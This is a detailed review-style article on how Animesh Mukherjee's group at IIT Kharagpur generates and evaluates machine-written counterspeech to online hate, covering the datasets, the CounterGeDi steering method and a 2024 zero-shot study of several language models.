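# How Animesh Mukherjee's group generates counterspeech with language models

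## What counterspeech is and how machine-written replies are trained and scored

Counterspeech is a direct reply to hateful or abusive speech that seeks to undermine it. It leaves the post up, whereas social media platforms mostly deal with hate by deleting posts or suspending accounts. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), which borrows its definition from Susan Benesch's Dangerous Speech Project, says a reply can succeed by persuading the person who posted the hate to stop, or by influencing the people reading along, for instance by showing that others find the post unacceptable. Since 2019, computer scientists have tried to produce such replies with language models, mainly as drafts for the volunteers and staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) who otherwise write each one by hand.

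Animesh Mukherjee, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, leads one of the groups that generate counterspeech with language models. His most frequent co-authors are Punyajoy Saha and Binny Mathew, and Mithun Das joins them on later datasets. The group releases its code under the name Hate-ALERT. Its two main studies of generation are CounterGeDi, a 2022 method for steering the tone of a reply, and a 2024 test of models that had not been trained on the task.

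Hate speech has no settled definition. Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019), in *CONAN*, cite UNESCO's, which covers expressions that advocate harm to people because they belong to a social or demographic group. Facebook's definition is wider and covers any direct attack on people over a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Datasets apply the term even more broadly. One mild example in CONAN reads "The veil is contrary to secularism", and an NGO worker's answer, in translation, is "On the contrary, secularism allows every citizen to freely profess his faith." The first sentence doesn't incite harm, but it is one of the stock arguments against Muslims that NGO staff meet often enough to prepare for.

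In 2016, Benesch and colleagues identified eight counterspeech strategies on Twitter. A survey by Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, illustrates most of them with replies to the claim that immigrants are stealing British resources. A reply can present facts (migrants pay in more than they take out), point out hypocrisy (Britain took a good deal from its colonies) or warn of consequences (spreading hate is illegal). It can claim affiliation, as when a fellow Briton agrees that life is hard but does not blame immigrants for it. It can also denounce the post or respond with humor. The other two strategies are tone, which ranges from empathetic to hostile, and the use of media such as images. Later researchers adjusted the list, and the CONAN team added the counter-question, which asks the poster to provide evidence or reconsider.

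### What the YouTube comments showed

Mukherjee's group began by studying the counterspeech people already write. For *Thou Shalt Not Hate* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Mathew, Saha and colleagues searched YouTube for phrases such as "I hate Jews", picked out by hand the videos that expressed hatred of Jews, Black people or LGBT people, and collected the comments underneath. Five students labelled 13,924 comments and judged that 6,898 of them opposed the hatred in the video. Two students read each comment, agreeing 90% of the time, and a third settled disputes. The students then marked every type of counterspeech in the opposing comments, using a version of Benesch's list that split tone into "positive tone" and "hostile language" and left out media.

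Hostility was by far the most common type, present in about 40% of the counterspeech. The next most common types depended on which community was targeted. People defending LGBT targets often used humour (618 comments) or pointed out hypocrisy (526). Under videos attacking Black people, commenters denounced the hatred (482) or warned of consequences (417). For Jews, the paper highlights positive tone (359), although it counts slightly more denunciations (376). Counterspeech received 3.0 likes on average, against 1.7 for other comments. The most-liked types were affiliation where Jews were the target, humour and pointing out hypocrisy for LGBT people, and warnings and denunciations for Black people.

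Mathew and colleagues read those likes as endorsement by the community, which goes further than the data allow, because a like does not show who gave it. Each community's comments also come from a different set of videos, so a difference between communities may only be a difference between videos. In a follow-up check, the annotators took ten comments for each type and community and judged whether the responses beneath agreed with them. They found agreement in 32 of 45 responses to warnings in defence of Jews, but in only one of 86 responses to affiliation in defence of Black people. With ten comments behind each figure, a single thread with many disagreeing responses can determine the result. The study is observational, with no random assignment of reply types, and Mathew and colleagues leave to future work whether counterspeech changes the minds of people who post hate. The study does show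 that people counter hate in different ways in different places, and the group later cited it as a reason to give users control over what a model drafts.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model takes in the hateful post *h* and whatever part of the reply exists so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply *r* of *n* tokens is the product of the steps:

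p(r | h) = p(r₁ | h) × p(r₂ | h, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | h, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is answering the remark about the veil and has written "On the contrary, secularism" so far. For the next word, it might give "allows" a probability of 0.30, "protects" 0.20 and "forbids" 0.05 (the numbers are invented). Programs usually pick at random from the likelier tokens, so the same post can get a different reply on each run. If the program picks "forbids", the argument is reversed, and the rest of the sentence has to follow from that word.

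Fine-tuning changes those probabilities. Researchers train a general language model further on pairs of hateful posts and replies, adjusting its internal weights to maximise the sum of log p(r | h) over all the pairs. This makes the replies in the data more probable, and the model picks up the length, tone and habits of whoever wrote them. Zero-shot use leaves the weights unchanged. The model receives the post, sometimes with an instruction or the opening words of a reply, but no examples of the task. *COUNTERGEDI* (Saha, Singh and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs* (Saha, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2, DialoGPT, FlanT5 and ChatGPT zero-shot. The zero-shot study still needed datasets to supply hateful posts and reference replies to compare with the output.

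### Who wrote the training data

Real replies collected from social media are awkward to train on. *Mining the online infosphere* (2021), a survey from Mukherjee's group, describes the group's own early attempt to collect them, a small set of hateful tweets and the replies they drew. Chung and colleagues, the CONAN team, reported that by 2019 more than 60% of those pairs had disappeared because tweets had been deleted. They also objected that many of the replies were offensive. The four datasets in the group's two main studies all contain replies that people produced for the purpose.

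Staff of three NGOs in Britain, France and Italy wrote both the hateful texts and the replies in CONAN. Trainers composed short Islamophobic texts typical of what they saw online. More than 100 operators wrote replies, taking about eight minutes each and following guidelines to use credible evidence and avoid abuse. The English part has only 136 original hateful texts. Annotators paraphrased each one twice, giving the 408 texts that the group counts. They attached the same replies to the paraphrases, so 1,288 written replies became 3,864 pairs. A random split of the pairs, such as CounterGeDi uses, can therefore put an identical reply in both the training and the test data.

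The Reddit and Gab sets pair real posts with crowd-written replies. Gab is a social network that many people joined after Twitter banned them. For *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (2019), Qian, Bethke and colleagues used hate keywords to find conversations, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to mark the hateful posts and write a response of at most 140 characters. The workers answered whole conversations, whereas Mukherjee's group matches replies with individual posts. The group has 41,580 Gab pairs but the workers wrote only 31,487 responses, so some responses must be paired with more than one post. The instructions warned against generic answers, but the workers still used stock responses, such as naming the offensive word and asking the user to stop using it.

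CONAN-MT, the multi-target successor to CONAN, is largely machine-drafted. In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) started with 880 pairs of hate speech and counterspeech written by 20 NGO experts, fine-tuned GPT-2 on them and had it generate new pairs. Reviewers accepted, corrected or discarded each pair, and the accepted ones went into the next round of training. The reviewers were three student interns with two weeks' training, though the 2024 paper from Mukherjee's group calls them experts. In the first round they accepted 1.5% of the drafts unchanged and another 36% after editing. By the fourth round, those shares had risen to 11% and 50%. A high score against these references therefore partly reflects similarity to edited GPT-2 drafts.

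| Dataset | Source of hateful posts | Source of replies | Distinct hateful posts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN (English) | NGO staff, plus paraphrases | NGO staff | 408 | 3,864 |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Crowd workers | 5,257 | 14,223 |
| Gab | Gab users | Crowd workers | 14,614 | 41,580 |
| CONAN-MT | NGO experts, then GPT-2 with human review | NGO experts, then GPT-2 with human review | 3,718 | 5,003 |

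### Overlap with a reference reply

Some automatic measures compare a generated reply with the reference reply in the dataset. BLEU computes the share of the generated reply's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for brevity. CounterGeDi reports BLEU-2, which counts single words and pairs of words. GLEU also computes the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the generated reply, and takes the lower of the two shares. GLEU is preferred in the 2024 study because BLEU suits whole collections better than single sentences. METEOR aligns the two texts word by word and gives credit for synonyms and shared stems. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Its scale has no fixed zero, so negative scores are normal.

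The veil example shows the weakness of counting matching words. If the NGO worker's answer is the reference, a model could produce the sensible reply "Keeping religion out of government does not tell women what they may wear" and get a BLEU-2 score of zero, because the reply shares no word with the reference. METEOR might count "religion" as a synonym of "faith". Another model could produce "On the contrary, secularism allows every citizen to ban the veil", which takes the opposite side. Eight of its eleven words and seven of its ten word pairs match the reference, giving a BLEU-2 score of about 65 out of 100. Chung and colleagues explain in their 2023 survey that nobody can collect every appropriate answer to a hateful post, so a low score may only mean that the model found a different one.

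Bland replies can also score well. Qian and colleagues calculated that answering every Gab post in their test set with "Please do not use derogatory language." would score 18.2 on METEOR, compared with 23.9 for their best system. The gap was wider on BLEU, at 4.2 against 15.0. Two models had nearly equal automatic scores, but human judges picked one model's Gab replies as the most effective 42% of the time and the other's 22% of the time. Researchers still use such measures. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes a newer dataset whose evaluation combines BLEU and a similar overlap measure with JudgeLM, a language model used as a judge.

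### Scores from classifiers

The other family needs no reference. A classifier, usually a small language model fine-tuned on labelled texts, scores the generated reply, in most cases with a confidence between 0 and 1. CounterGeDi uses classifiers for politeness, emotion and toxicity. The 2024 study adds a counterspeech score, which is the confidence that a text is counterspeech. It also uses a type classifier to compute type precision, the share of replies classified as the type the researchers asked for.

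These scores are only as reliable as the classifiers that produce them. Saha and colleagues trained the counterspeech classifier on the YouTube comments, after relabelling as "not counterspeech" the hostile replies that the earlier study had counted as counterspeech. Its F1 score is 0.7, where 1 would mean no errors. Its input is the reply without the hateful post, so a firm denunciation of racism can score highly as an answer to a post about women.

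Both main studies measure toxicity with HateXplain, the group's own model. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab and had three crowd workers label each as hateful, offensive or normal and highlight the words that justified the label. Their best model classified 69.8% of test posts correctly. The generation studies use a simpler version that only separates toxic from non-toxic, which is an easier task, so the 69.8% figure is not its accuracy. CounterGeDi reports the model's confidence that a reply is non-toxic, so higher scores are better, while the 2024 study reports the confidence that a reply is toxic, so lower scores are better.

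HateXplain was trained on posts, and counterspeech is an unusual kind of post because it often names the group under attack and sometimes repeats the slur it objects to. Mathew and colleagues warn that hate detectors tend to flag harmless mentions of frequently attacked groups, and their best model still handled some communities much worse than others. The labels are also unreliable. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed the 597 test posts, out of 1,922, on which a new model disagreed with the HateXplain labels, and judged 335 of the labels problematic. That is 17% of the test set, and they did not examine the posts on which the model and labels agreed. CounterGeDi and the 2024 study are both affected by any errors the HateXplain model learned from such labels, so neither can independently check the other's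 toxicity results.

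## Controlling politeness, toxicity and emotion with CounterGeDi

A fine-tuned model copies the tone of the replies it was trained on, and its user cannot choose another. CounterGeDi lets the user ask for more politeness, less toxicity, or more joy, anger, sadness or fear. It does this by altering the probabilities of the next token during generation, without changing the fine-tuned model. Saha and colleagues took politeness and low toxicity from Benesch's advice to show empathy and avoid hostility. They added the emotions hoping to make replies more effective. Sadness, for example, might suit a writer who identifies with the group under attack, though they suggest no particular use for fear.

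### The parts of the pipeline

The replies come from a version of DialoGPT with 345 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on each of three datasets, CONAN, Reddit and Gab. They trained each copy for up to ten passes through its data and kept the version that best predicted the replies in a validation set. To save computing power, they left six of the model's 24 layers unchanged.

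They then trained six discriminators, one GPT-2 model per attribute, on texts unrelated to counterspeech. For politeness they used 1.39 million posts sorted into nine classes, counting the top class as polite and the other eight as not polite. They trained the toxicity discriminator on comments released for a public competition, and the other four on about 417,000 posts labelled by emotion, each with one emotion as the target and the rest as its opposite. As a result, any discriminator works with any of the three reply models, and nobody has to label counterspeech by tone.

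The first ten tokens of a reply are generated without control, because the discriminators need some text to work on. Ten tokens can be most of a first sentence, so the reply's argument may be set before control begins. After that, DialoGPT takes in the hateful post and the reply so far, while the discriminators take in only the reply, so they cannot measure whether it answers the post.

### How a discriminator changes the next word

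The steering rule comes from *GeDi* (2020), by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues at the software company Salesforce. It multiplies two probabilities:

P(token | attribute) ∝ P_LM(token) × P(attribute | text with token)^ω

P_LM is the probability from the reply model, here DialoGPT. The other factor is the discriminator's estimate that the text has the attribute once the token is added. The exponent ω sets how much that estimate counts, and the sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For several attributes, CounterGeDi multiplies in one factor for each, an extension that Krause and colleagues had suggested for future work:

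P(token | attributes) ∝ P_LM(token) × P(attribute₁ | text with token)^ω₁ × … × P(attributeₙ | text with token)^ωₙ

An ordinary classifier would have to process every candidate token separately, which means tens of thousands of runs for each word of the reply. GeDi avoids this by using a language model as the classifier. During training, each text carries a label such as "true" for polite or "false" for not polite. The model can then compute how probable a text is under either label, and Bayes' rule turns the two figures into the probability of the label:

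P(polite | text) = P(polite) × P(text | polite) / [P(polite) × P(text | polite) + P(not polite) × P(text | not polite)]

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so running it once for each of the two labels covers the whole vocabulary. Krause and colleagues estimate that this reduces computation roughly 10,000-fold. Their full formula also raises each text probability to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a learned constant. This makes the method more robust for texts of different lengths.

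Comparing the two labels also largely cancels out whatever the polite and impolite training texts have in common, which matters for discriminators trained on unrelated posts. Krause and colleagues showed this with a model trained on film reviews. When the model itself continued passages from books in a positive tone, human raters thought 55% of the results resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when it only guided GPT-2.

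Suppose DialoGPT gives the word "stop" a probability of 0.6 and "please" 0.4 (the numbers are invented). With "stop" added, the discriminator gives the text four times the probability under "not polite" as under "polite". If the two labels start out equally likely and we ignore the correction for length, P(polite) is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. With "please" added, the text is nine times as probable under "polite", so P(polite) is 0.9. At ω = 1, multiplying each word's probability by its P(polite) gives 0.12 for "stop" and 0.36 for "please". These rescale to 0.25 and 0.75, which makes "please" the more likely word. At ω = 0.5, the rule uses the square roots of 0.2 and 0.9, which shifts the probabilities less, to 0.41 and 0.59.

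CounterGeDi uses a weight of 1 for a single attribute and 0.5 each for two. For three, it gives politeness and low toxicity 0.3 each and the emotion 0.4. Krause and colleagues set the weight, ω, to 30 in most of their experiments, which would leave "stop" with practically no chance of being chosen in the example. But CounterGeDi may steer harder than its lower weights suggest, because Saha and colleagues write that they kept GeDi's other settings, which include a filter that discards tokens with a low attribute probability. With the thresholds Krause and colleagues used for most attributes, the filter would discard "stop" in the example.

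### Scores with one attribute and with three

Separate classifiers scored the output. In the table below, politeness runs from 0 to 7 and the other scores from 0 to 1. The fourth column gives each score when the researchers controlled that attribute alone, and the last column gives the scores when they controlled the attributes jointly.

| Dataset | Score | No control | Single control | Joy, politeness and low toxicity together |
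|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN | Politeness | 3.91 | 4.54 | 4.13 |
| CONAN | Non-toxicity | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| CONAN | Joy | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Reddit | Politeness | 5.24 | 6.05 | 5.79 |
| Reddit | Non-toxicity | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reddit | Joy | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gab | Politeness | 5.14 | 6.11 | 5.68 |
| Gab | Non-toxicity | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gab | Joy | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

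Controlling one attribute at a time raised every score, but some stayed low. Sadness reached only 0.08 to 0.10 and fear 0.02 to 0.05. Fear on CONAN rose fivefold, but only from 0.01 to 0.05, so the percentage gain obscures how low the score remained. Anger scored somewhat higher, reaching 0.11 on CONAN and about 0.27 on the other two datasets.

The abstract of the published version reports a "significant improvement over single attribute results" when politeness, joy and low toxicity are controlled together. This holds for joy and non-toxicity, but on all three datasets politeness was lower than when it was controlled alone, though still higher than without control. Some loss is expected because the weight on politeness drops from 1 to 0.3 in the combined setting.

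The rise in joy is harder to explain, because joy's weight drops too. In an appendix, Saha and colleagues removed one discriminator at a time. With only the politeness and toxicity discriminators, joy scored 0.37 on CONAN, 0.76 on Reddit and 0.82 on Gab, each higher than with the joy discriminator alone. Perhaps the classifier counts polite phrases such as "thank you" as joy. Removing the toxicity discriminator lowered non-toxicity by at most 0.02, so most of the joint gain in non-toxicity seems to come from steering towards politeness and joy.

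Attributes can also conflict with each other. When the researchers combined politeness and low toxicity with anger, the politeness score fell to 3.06 on CONAN, 4.24 on Reddit and 4.11 on Gab, lower than with no control. The paper reports identical politeness scores for the combinations with sadness and with fear on CONAN (3.56) and Reddit (4.00), which may be a copying error.

### The older baseline and the data split

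Saha and colleagues also compared DialoGPT with Generate, Prune, Select (GPS), a 2021 system. GPS generates a large pool of candidate replies with an older type of neural network, discards the ungrammatical ones and selects a reply by its similarity to the hateful post. It scored between 1.46 and 2.01 for politeness, far below even uncontrolled DialoGPT. Its replies also stayed close to its training data. The paper measures novelty as 1 minus a reply's word overlap with the most similar training sentence, and GPS scored 0.15 to 0.30, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for DialoGPT.

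Yet GPS had the higher BLEU-2 score on every dataset, and on CONAN it scored 41.5 against 12.7. The random split of the pairs, with 80% going to training, may have contributed to this gap. A CONAN post appears in more than nine pairs on average, so almost every post in the test set should also be in the training set. Each reply appears in three pairs. The chance that both other copies of a test reply missed the training set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 96% of the test replies would have an identical copy there.

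This is an inference from the paper's description of the split. The instructions that Saha and colleagues published with their code cover training the model and generating replies, but not dividing the pairs. If the inference is right, a system that nearly copies its training replies has an advantage on CONAN, and the BLEU-2 scores there are weak evidence of how either system would handle a new post. The comparison between controlled and uncontrolled replies is less affected, because both come from the same fine-tuned model.

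### What human readers noticed

Two doctoral and three undergraduate students rated the replies. For each dataset and attribute, there were 20 sets of three replies, one each from GPS, uncontrolled DialoGPT and controlled DialoGPT, shuffled and without labels. Two students rated each reply from 0 to 5 for the attribute. Saha and colleagues left toxicity out of these ratings because the automatic scores with and without control were so close.

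With politeness control, the students' average politeness rating rose from 0.59 to 2.00 on CONAN, from 2.66 to 3.50 on Reddit and from 2.17 to 3.21 on Gab. Across the five attributes and three datasets, control raised the rating in 13 of 15 cases. The exceptions were fear on Reddit, which fell from 1.33 to 1.25, and joy on CONAN, which fell from 2.50 to 1.00, below the 1.30 for GPS.

That fall contradicts one of the paper's headline results, an 88% rise in the joy classifier's score on the same dataset, and it is the only human evidence on that result. With only twenty sets, chance may have played a part, and the paper reports neither how much the students agreed nor any margin of error. The students rated only the amount of the attribute, so their answers don't show whether a controlled reply still countered the post.

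### Cheerful nonsense and other failures

The paper's examples suggest that many did not. One post uses a slur for disabled people to mock the idea of privilege. Without control, the model objected to the slur. When steered toward joy, it made some remarks about open-mindedness and then wrote "mwahaha peace out and cool weather. keep hydrated npcs." An "NPC" is a background character in a video game, and the term is also used as an online insult. The paper gives no score for this reply, but the joy classifier measures only joy, so it would not lower the score for incoherence. Another "joy" reply, to an antisemitic post, complains about a word used for Muslims. An "anger" reply to an anti-Muslim post contains the line "Islam can lead the way to salvation, but no one believes that."

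The automatic checks are poor at catching such failures. The researchers measured fluency with a classifier of grammatical acceptability. Its score fell in 12 of 18 single-attribute tests, for example from 0.78 to 0.72 for polite replies on CONAN, and rose in five. When they steered towards joy, politeness and low toxicity together, it rose slightly on all three datasets. The replies therefore became only modestly less grammatical, but a grammatical reply can still be meaningless. The researchers measured relevance with BLEU-2, which stayed between 11.6 and 13.8 on CONAN. On Reddit and Gab it rose under every individual control, including anger and fear. There is no obvious reason why steering towards fear would make a reply more relevant, so BLEU-2 is probably measuring something else.

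Some of the nonsense may come from the sampling settings rather than the discriminators. To get more varied replies, Saha and colleagues used a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and a penalty of 3.5 on repeated tokens. The GeDi experiments used a penalty of 1.2 and always chose the most probable token.

The toxicity discriminator had an F1 score of 0.60, while the other five scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It was right 85% of the time, but labelling every comment non-toxic would have been right 96% of the time, because only 4% of the comments in its test set were toxic. It was better at ranking comments. Given one toxic and one non-toxic comment, it would rate the toxic one as more toxic about 84% of the time, which is enough to push a reply in the right direction on average.

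GeDi can also reduce toxicity in other settings. In a human evaluation by Krause and colleagues, it lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2's output from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of quality. They had to correct a side effect of their toxicity discriminator, which sometimes cut texts off mid-sentence. The discriminator could classify a text as non-toxic with high confidence only after the text had ended, so it favored ending early.

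### From reweighting tokens to training on labelled replies

Later systems mostly build the control into the reply model or its instructions. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) lists four state-of-the-art strategies: prompting a large model, generating several replies and selecting one, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output with the desired properties. None of them reweights tokens with a separate discriminator. GeDi requires next-token probabilities from the reply model and a discriminator that splits text into the same tokens, so it cannot work with a chat service that returns only finished text.

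CoARL, the system in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024), first learns to explain what a hateful post implies, then to write replies with one of four intents (positive, informative, questioning or denouncing). Finally, reinforcement learning rewards effective and non-toxic replies. Its dataset has 13,952 replies to 3,488 posts.

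For HiPPrO, Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty (2025), in *Counterspeech the ultimate shield! Multi-Conditioned Counterspeech Generation through Attributed Prefix Learning*, had annotators label each reply in the same data as angry, disgusted, joyful, sad or surprised. They left the weights of a large FLAN-T5 model unchanged and trained prefixes, small sets of numbers that feed into each layer and steer the output. They trained the prefixes for strategy first, then kept those fixed while training a second set for emotion. Finally, they adjusted the prefixes to make the human-written reply more probable than the system's own attempt. Unlike CounterGeDi, HiPPrO needs thousands of labelled counterspeech replies, but it learns tone from replies to actual hateful posts and has the post as input throughout.

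Kumar and colleagues cite CounterGeDi as earlier work on style but do not compare HiPPrO with it, so their results don't show which controls tone better. Their baselines include GPS, CoARL, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DialoGPT on its own. A classifier judged how well replies matched the requested strategy, and HiPPrO scored 0.929, compared with 0.714 for DialoGPT and 0.545 for GPT-4. The improvement of about 38 points that they highlight is over GPT-4, while the gain over DialoGPT is about 21 points.

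In a human evaluation, 35 judges compared a sample of 30 replies and preferred HiPPrO to GPT-4 in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the criterion. Emotion is the attribute that both HiPPrO and CounterGeDi control. HiPPrO scored 0.706 for matching the requested emotion, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, given only an instruction and no examples, scored 0.790 and 0.783. The classifier that produced these scores was right 75% of the time on test data. It was trained on the same dataset as HiPPrO, which should have favoured HiPPrO, if anything.

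## Prompting a model without training, and where training data still helps

In 2024, a year before HiPPrO, Saha and colleagues in Mukherjee's group tested how well four models generate counterspeech without being trained for it. They gave the models hateful posts and scored the output. GPT-2 was trained to continue text from web pages linked on Reddit. DialoGPT is the conversation model from CounterGeDi, here without fine-tuning. Flan-T5 is a Google model trained to follow written instructions, and ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They tested GPT-2 and DialoGPT with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and Flan-T5 with 80, 250 and 750 million. The test data were 500 posts each from Reddit and Gab, and a fifth of the distinct posts in CONAN and CONAN-MT.

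According to the paper, the three smaller models received only the post, while ChatGPT also received a standing instruction that described it as an assistant "that generates counterspeech". GPT-2's input therefore didn't indicate that the text should oppose the post, and Flan-T5 had no instruction to follow. Some of ChatGPT's lead may come from its instruction rather than the model.

### Three ways to choose the opening words

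The researchers also tried to control the type of counterspeech by fixing the first few words of the reply. They took 4,868 replies already labelled by type, from the YouTube comments and a dataset by the CONAN team. They set aside 30% as a source of openings and used the other 70% for the type classifier. The six types were facts, denouncing, humour, hypocrisy, questions and affiliation.

For the manual method, two of the researchers read the replies and wrote two or three openings per type, such as "This is a fact". The frequency method took the first four words of every reply and kept the five most common openings for each type, such as "the vast majority of". The cluster-centred method used a language model to convert each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings had similar numbers. An algorithm then grouped the replies of each type into about 16 clusters.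 The researchers took the three replies nearest the centre of each of the ten largest clusters and kept their first four words, which gave 30 openings per type, including "the myth that muslims".

For each reply, the program picked one opening at random. It added the opening to the end of the post for the smaller models, and prompted ChatGPT to start the reply with it.

### ChatGPT's lead

Without any opening, ChatGPT scored between 0.85 and 0.95 for counterspeech on the four datasets. The best GPT-2 scores ranged from 0.31 on Gab to 0.56 on CONAN-MT, while DialoGPT never scored above 0.16. ChatGPT's replies were also the most similar to the reference replies, though still not very similar. Its METEOR score on Gab was 0.17, about what Qian and colleagues got on their own Gab test posts by repeating one stock sentence.

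A later paper from the group gives a reason to be careful with the counterspeech score. In *CROWDCOUNTER*, Saha, Datta and colleagues (2024) applied the same classifier to replies written by crowd workers, which averaged 0.48 for Gab and 0.49 for Reddit. ChatGPT had scored 0.90 and 0.85 on posts from those datasets. ChatGPT's replies may have been that much better, but the classifier may also give higher scores to explicit condemnation, which ChatGPT produces readily. For example, its answer to a post blaming Jews for the September 11 attacks begins "It is unfair and untrue to suggest".

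ChatGPT's replies were harder to read. They scored about 30 out of 100 for Flesch reading ease, a level usually associated with university texts, while most of the other models scored between 41 and 74. A higher score doesn't mean a reply is clearer, because the score depends only on sentence and word length. Shorter sentences and words raise it, so short fragments of nonsense can score well.

DialoGPT and every version of GPT-2 and Flan-T5 scored higher than ChatGPT on counter-argument for Gab and Reddit. On Gab, for instance, DialoGPT scored 0.53 to 0.56 and ChatGPT 0.46. This is weak evidence against ChatGPT. The researchers trained the counter-argument classifier on equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing argument pairs, and its F1 score was only 0.62, where guessing would give about 0.5. All the models scored between 0.46 and 0.65, so the classifier rarely labeled a response with high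 confidence.

### Does toxicity grow with model size?

The study's abstract says that toxicity increases by 25% with model size, and its introduction reports this increase for both GPT-2 and DialoGPT. The table lists the toxicity scores for each model, from its smallest version to its largest.

| Model | CONAN-MT | CONAN | Gab | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.13, 0.18, 0.19 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.15, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 |
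| DialoGPT | 0.24, 0.19, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.37 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.11 |
| ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

On three datasets, GPT-2 fits the claim that bigger models write more toxic replies, although the largest rise is only 0.06. DialoGPT's toxicity stays flat across sizes on Gab and Reddit. On the other two datasets, its largest version is the most toxic, but its middle version is the least toxic. Flan-T5's toxicity shows no trend with size. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) is presumably far larger than the other models, though OpenAI has not published its size, and its scores are close to theirs. It was also trained differently, including adjustment to human feedback, so comparing it with the others can't isolate the effect of size. But the comparison does rule out a simple rule that toxicity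 rises with size.

The choice of posts seems to matter at least as much. Even ChatGPT's replies had a toxicity score of 0.23 on CONAN, where all the posts are about Muslims. A reply that defends Muslims will usually name them, which can itself raise the score.

The claim has since spread without these details. In *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of harmful content and language models, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that larger models produce more fluent but also more toxic replies, citing only the 2024 study. In the slides for the group's own talk, Saha and colleagues concluded more cautiously that larger models do not necessarily produce better counterspeech.

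### Fact-styled replies and borrowed identities

Type precision varied widely between types of counterspeech. With the most frequent openings, ChatGPT reached 0.94 for facts on CONAN-MT and 0.96 on CONAN. Saha and colleagues call these "fact-styled statements" in a footnote and do not claim that their content is true. ChatGPT also tended towards this type without an opening, scoring 0.88 on Gab, where every kind of opening lowered the score.

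ChatGPT never scored above 0.02 for humour. DialoGPT reached 0.75 on Reddit with manual openings such as "This is funny", but it scored 0.47 there without any opening. Its counterspeech scores on Reddit were below 0.1, so much of this humour was probably not counterspeech. The classifier has to assign one of the six types to every text, including chatter. One DialoGPT reply to a post about Muslims "taking over our countries" starts with "lol", followed by a remark about lost irony.

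ChatGPT's average score for affiliation rose from about 0.04 without an opening to 0.52 with the most frequent openings, which include "i am jewish and" and "i am a muslim". In one example, which the paper lists under facts, ChatGPT's reply to a post saying that women should not be allowed to vote begins "I am a Muslim and in our faith". ChatGPT has no faith, so the statement is true only if the person who posts the reply is Muslim.

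The opening words may explain much of this result. The slides show three of the five most frequent affiliation openings, two of which name a religion, and the paper gives another that does, "I am a christian". If three of the five name a religion and the classifier counts only replies that start with one of those as affiliation, ChatGPT would score about 0.6, close to its actual 0.52. The manual openings for affiliation, such as "I have met", name no religion, and with them ChatGPT scored between 0.02 and 0.07. The classifier was also trained on replies from the same labelled pool that supplied the frequent openings, so it had probably seen the common ones many times.

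Yet the text after the opening must matter too, at least if the classifier received the whole reply. DialoGPT never got above 0.10 for affiliation with the same frequent openings. The evidence is even clearer for questions. The type classifier recognises them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.97 on human-written replies, but no model reached 0.1 even with openings such as "why do you think". Removing the openings and scoring the remaining text would help check this, but the paper reports no such test.

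### What the human check can support

Saha and colleagues compared two of their automatic measures, the counterspeech score and BLEURT, with human judgement. For each measure, they asked hate speech researchers to rate the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring replies from 1 to 5. The correlation with these ratings was 0.45 for the counterspeech score and 0.56 for BLEURT, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They say this affirms the measures' reliability.

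Leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation, because it is easier to tell very good replies from very bad ones than to rank ordinary ones. If *r* is the correlation over all replies, and the selected scores are *k* times as spread out as the full set, a simple linear model predicts a correlation in the sample of

r_sample = k·r / √(1 − r² + k²·r²)

The paper does not report the spread. If *k* were 2, a sample correlation of 0.45 would correspond to only about 0.24 over all replies. The measures can probably separate the best output from the worst, which supports ChatGPT's large lead over DialoGPT. They are much less useful for detecting small differences, such as those between two sizes of GPT-2.

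The group used the same design for CrowdCounter, with four experts and the ten best and ten worst replies of each type. The correlations for the counterspeech score were between 0.52 and 0.77. BLEURT's correlations ranged from 0.71 for replies that shame the poster to 0.17 for questions, so BLEURT is a weak measure of a question's quality even on extreme cases.

### Bengali and Hindi

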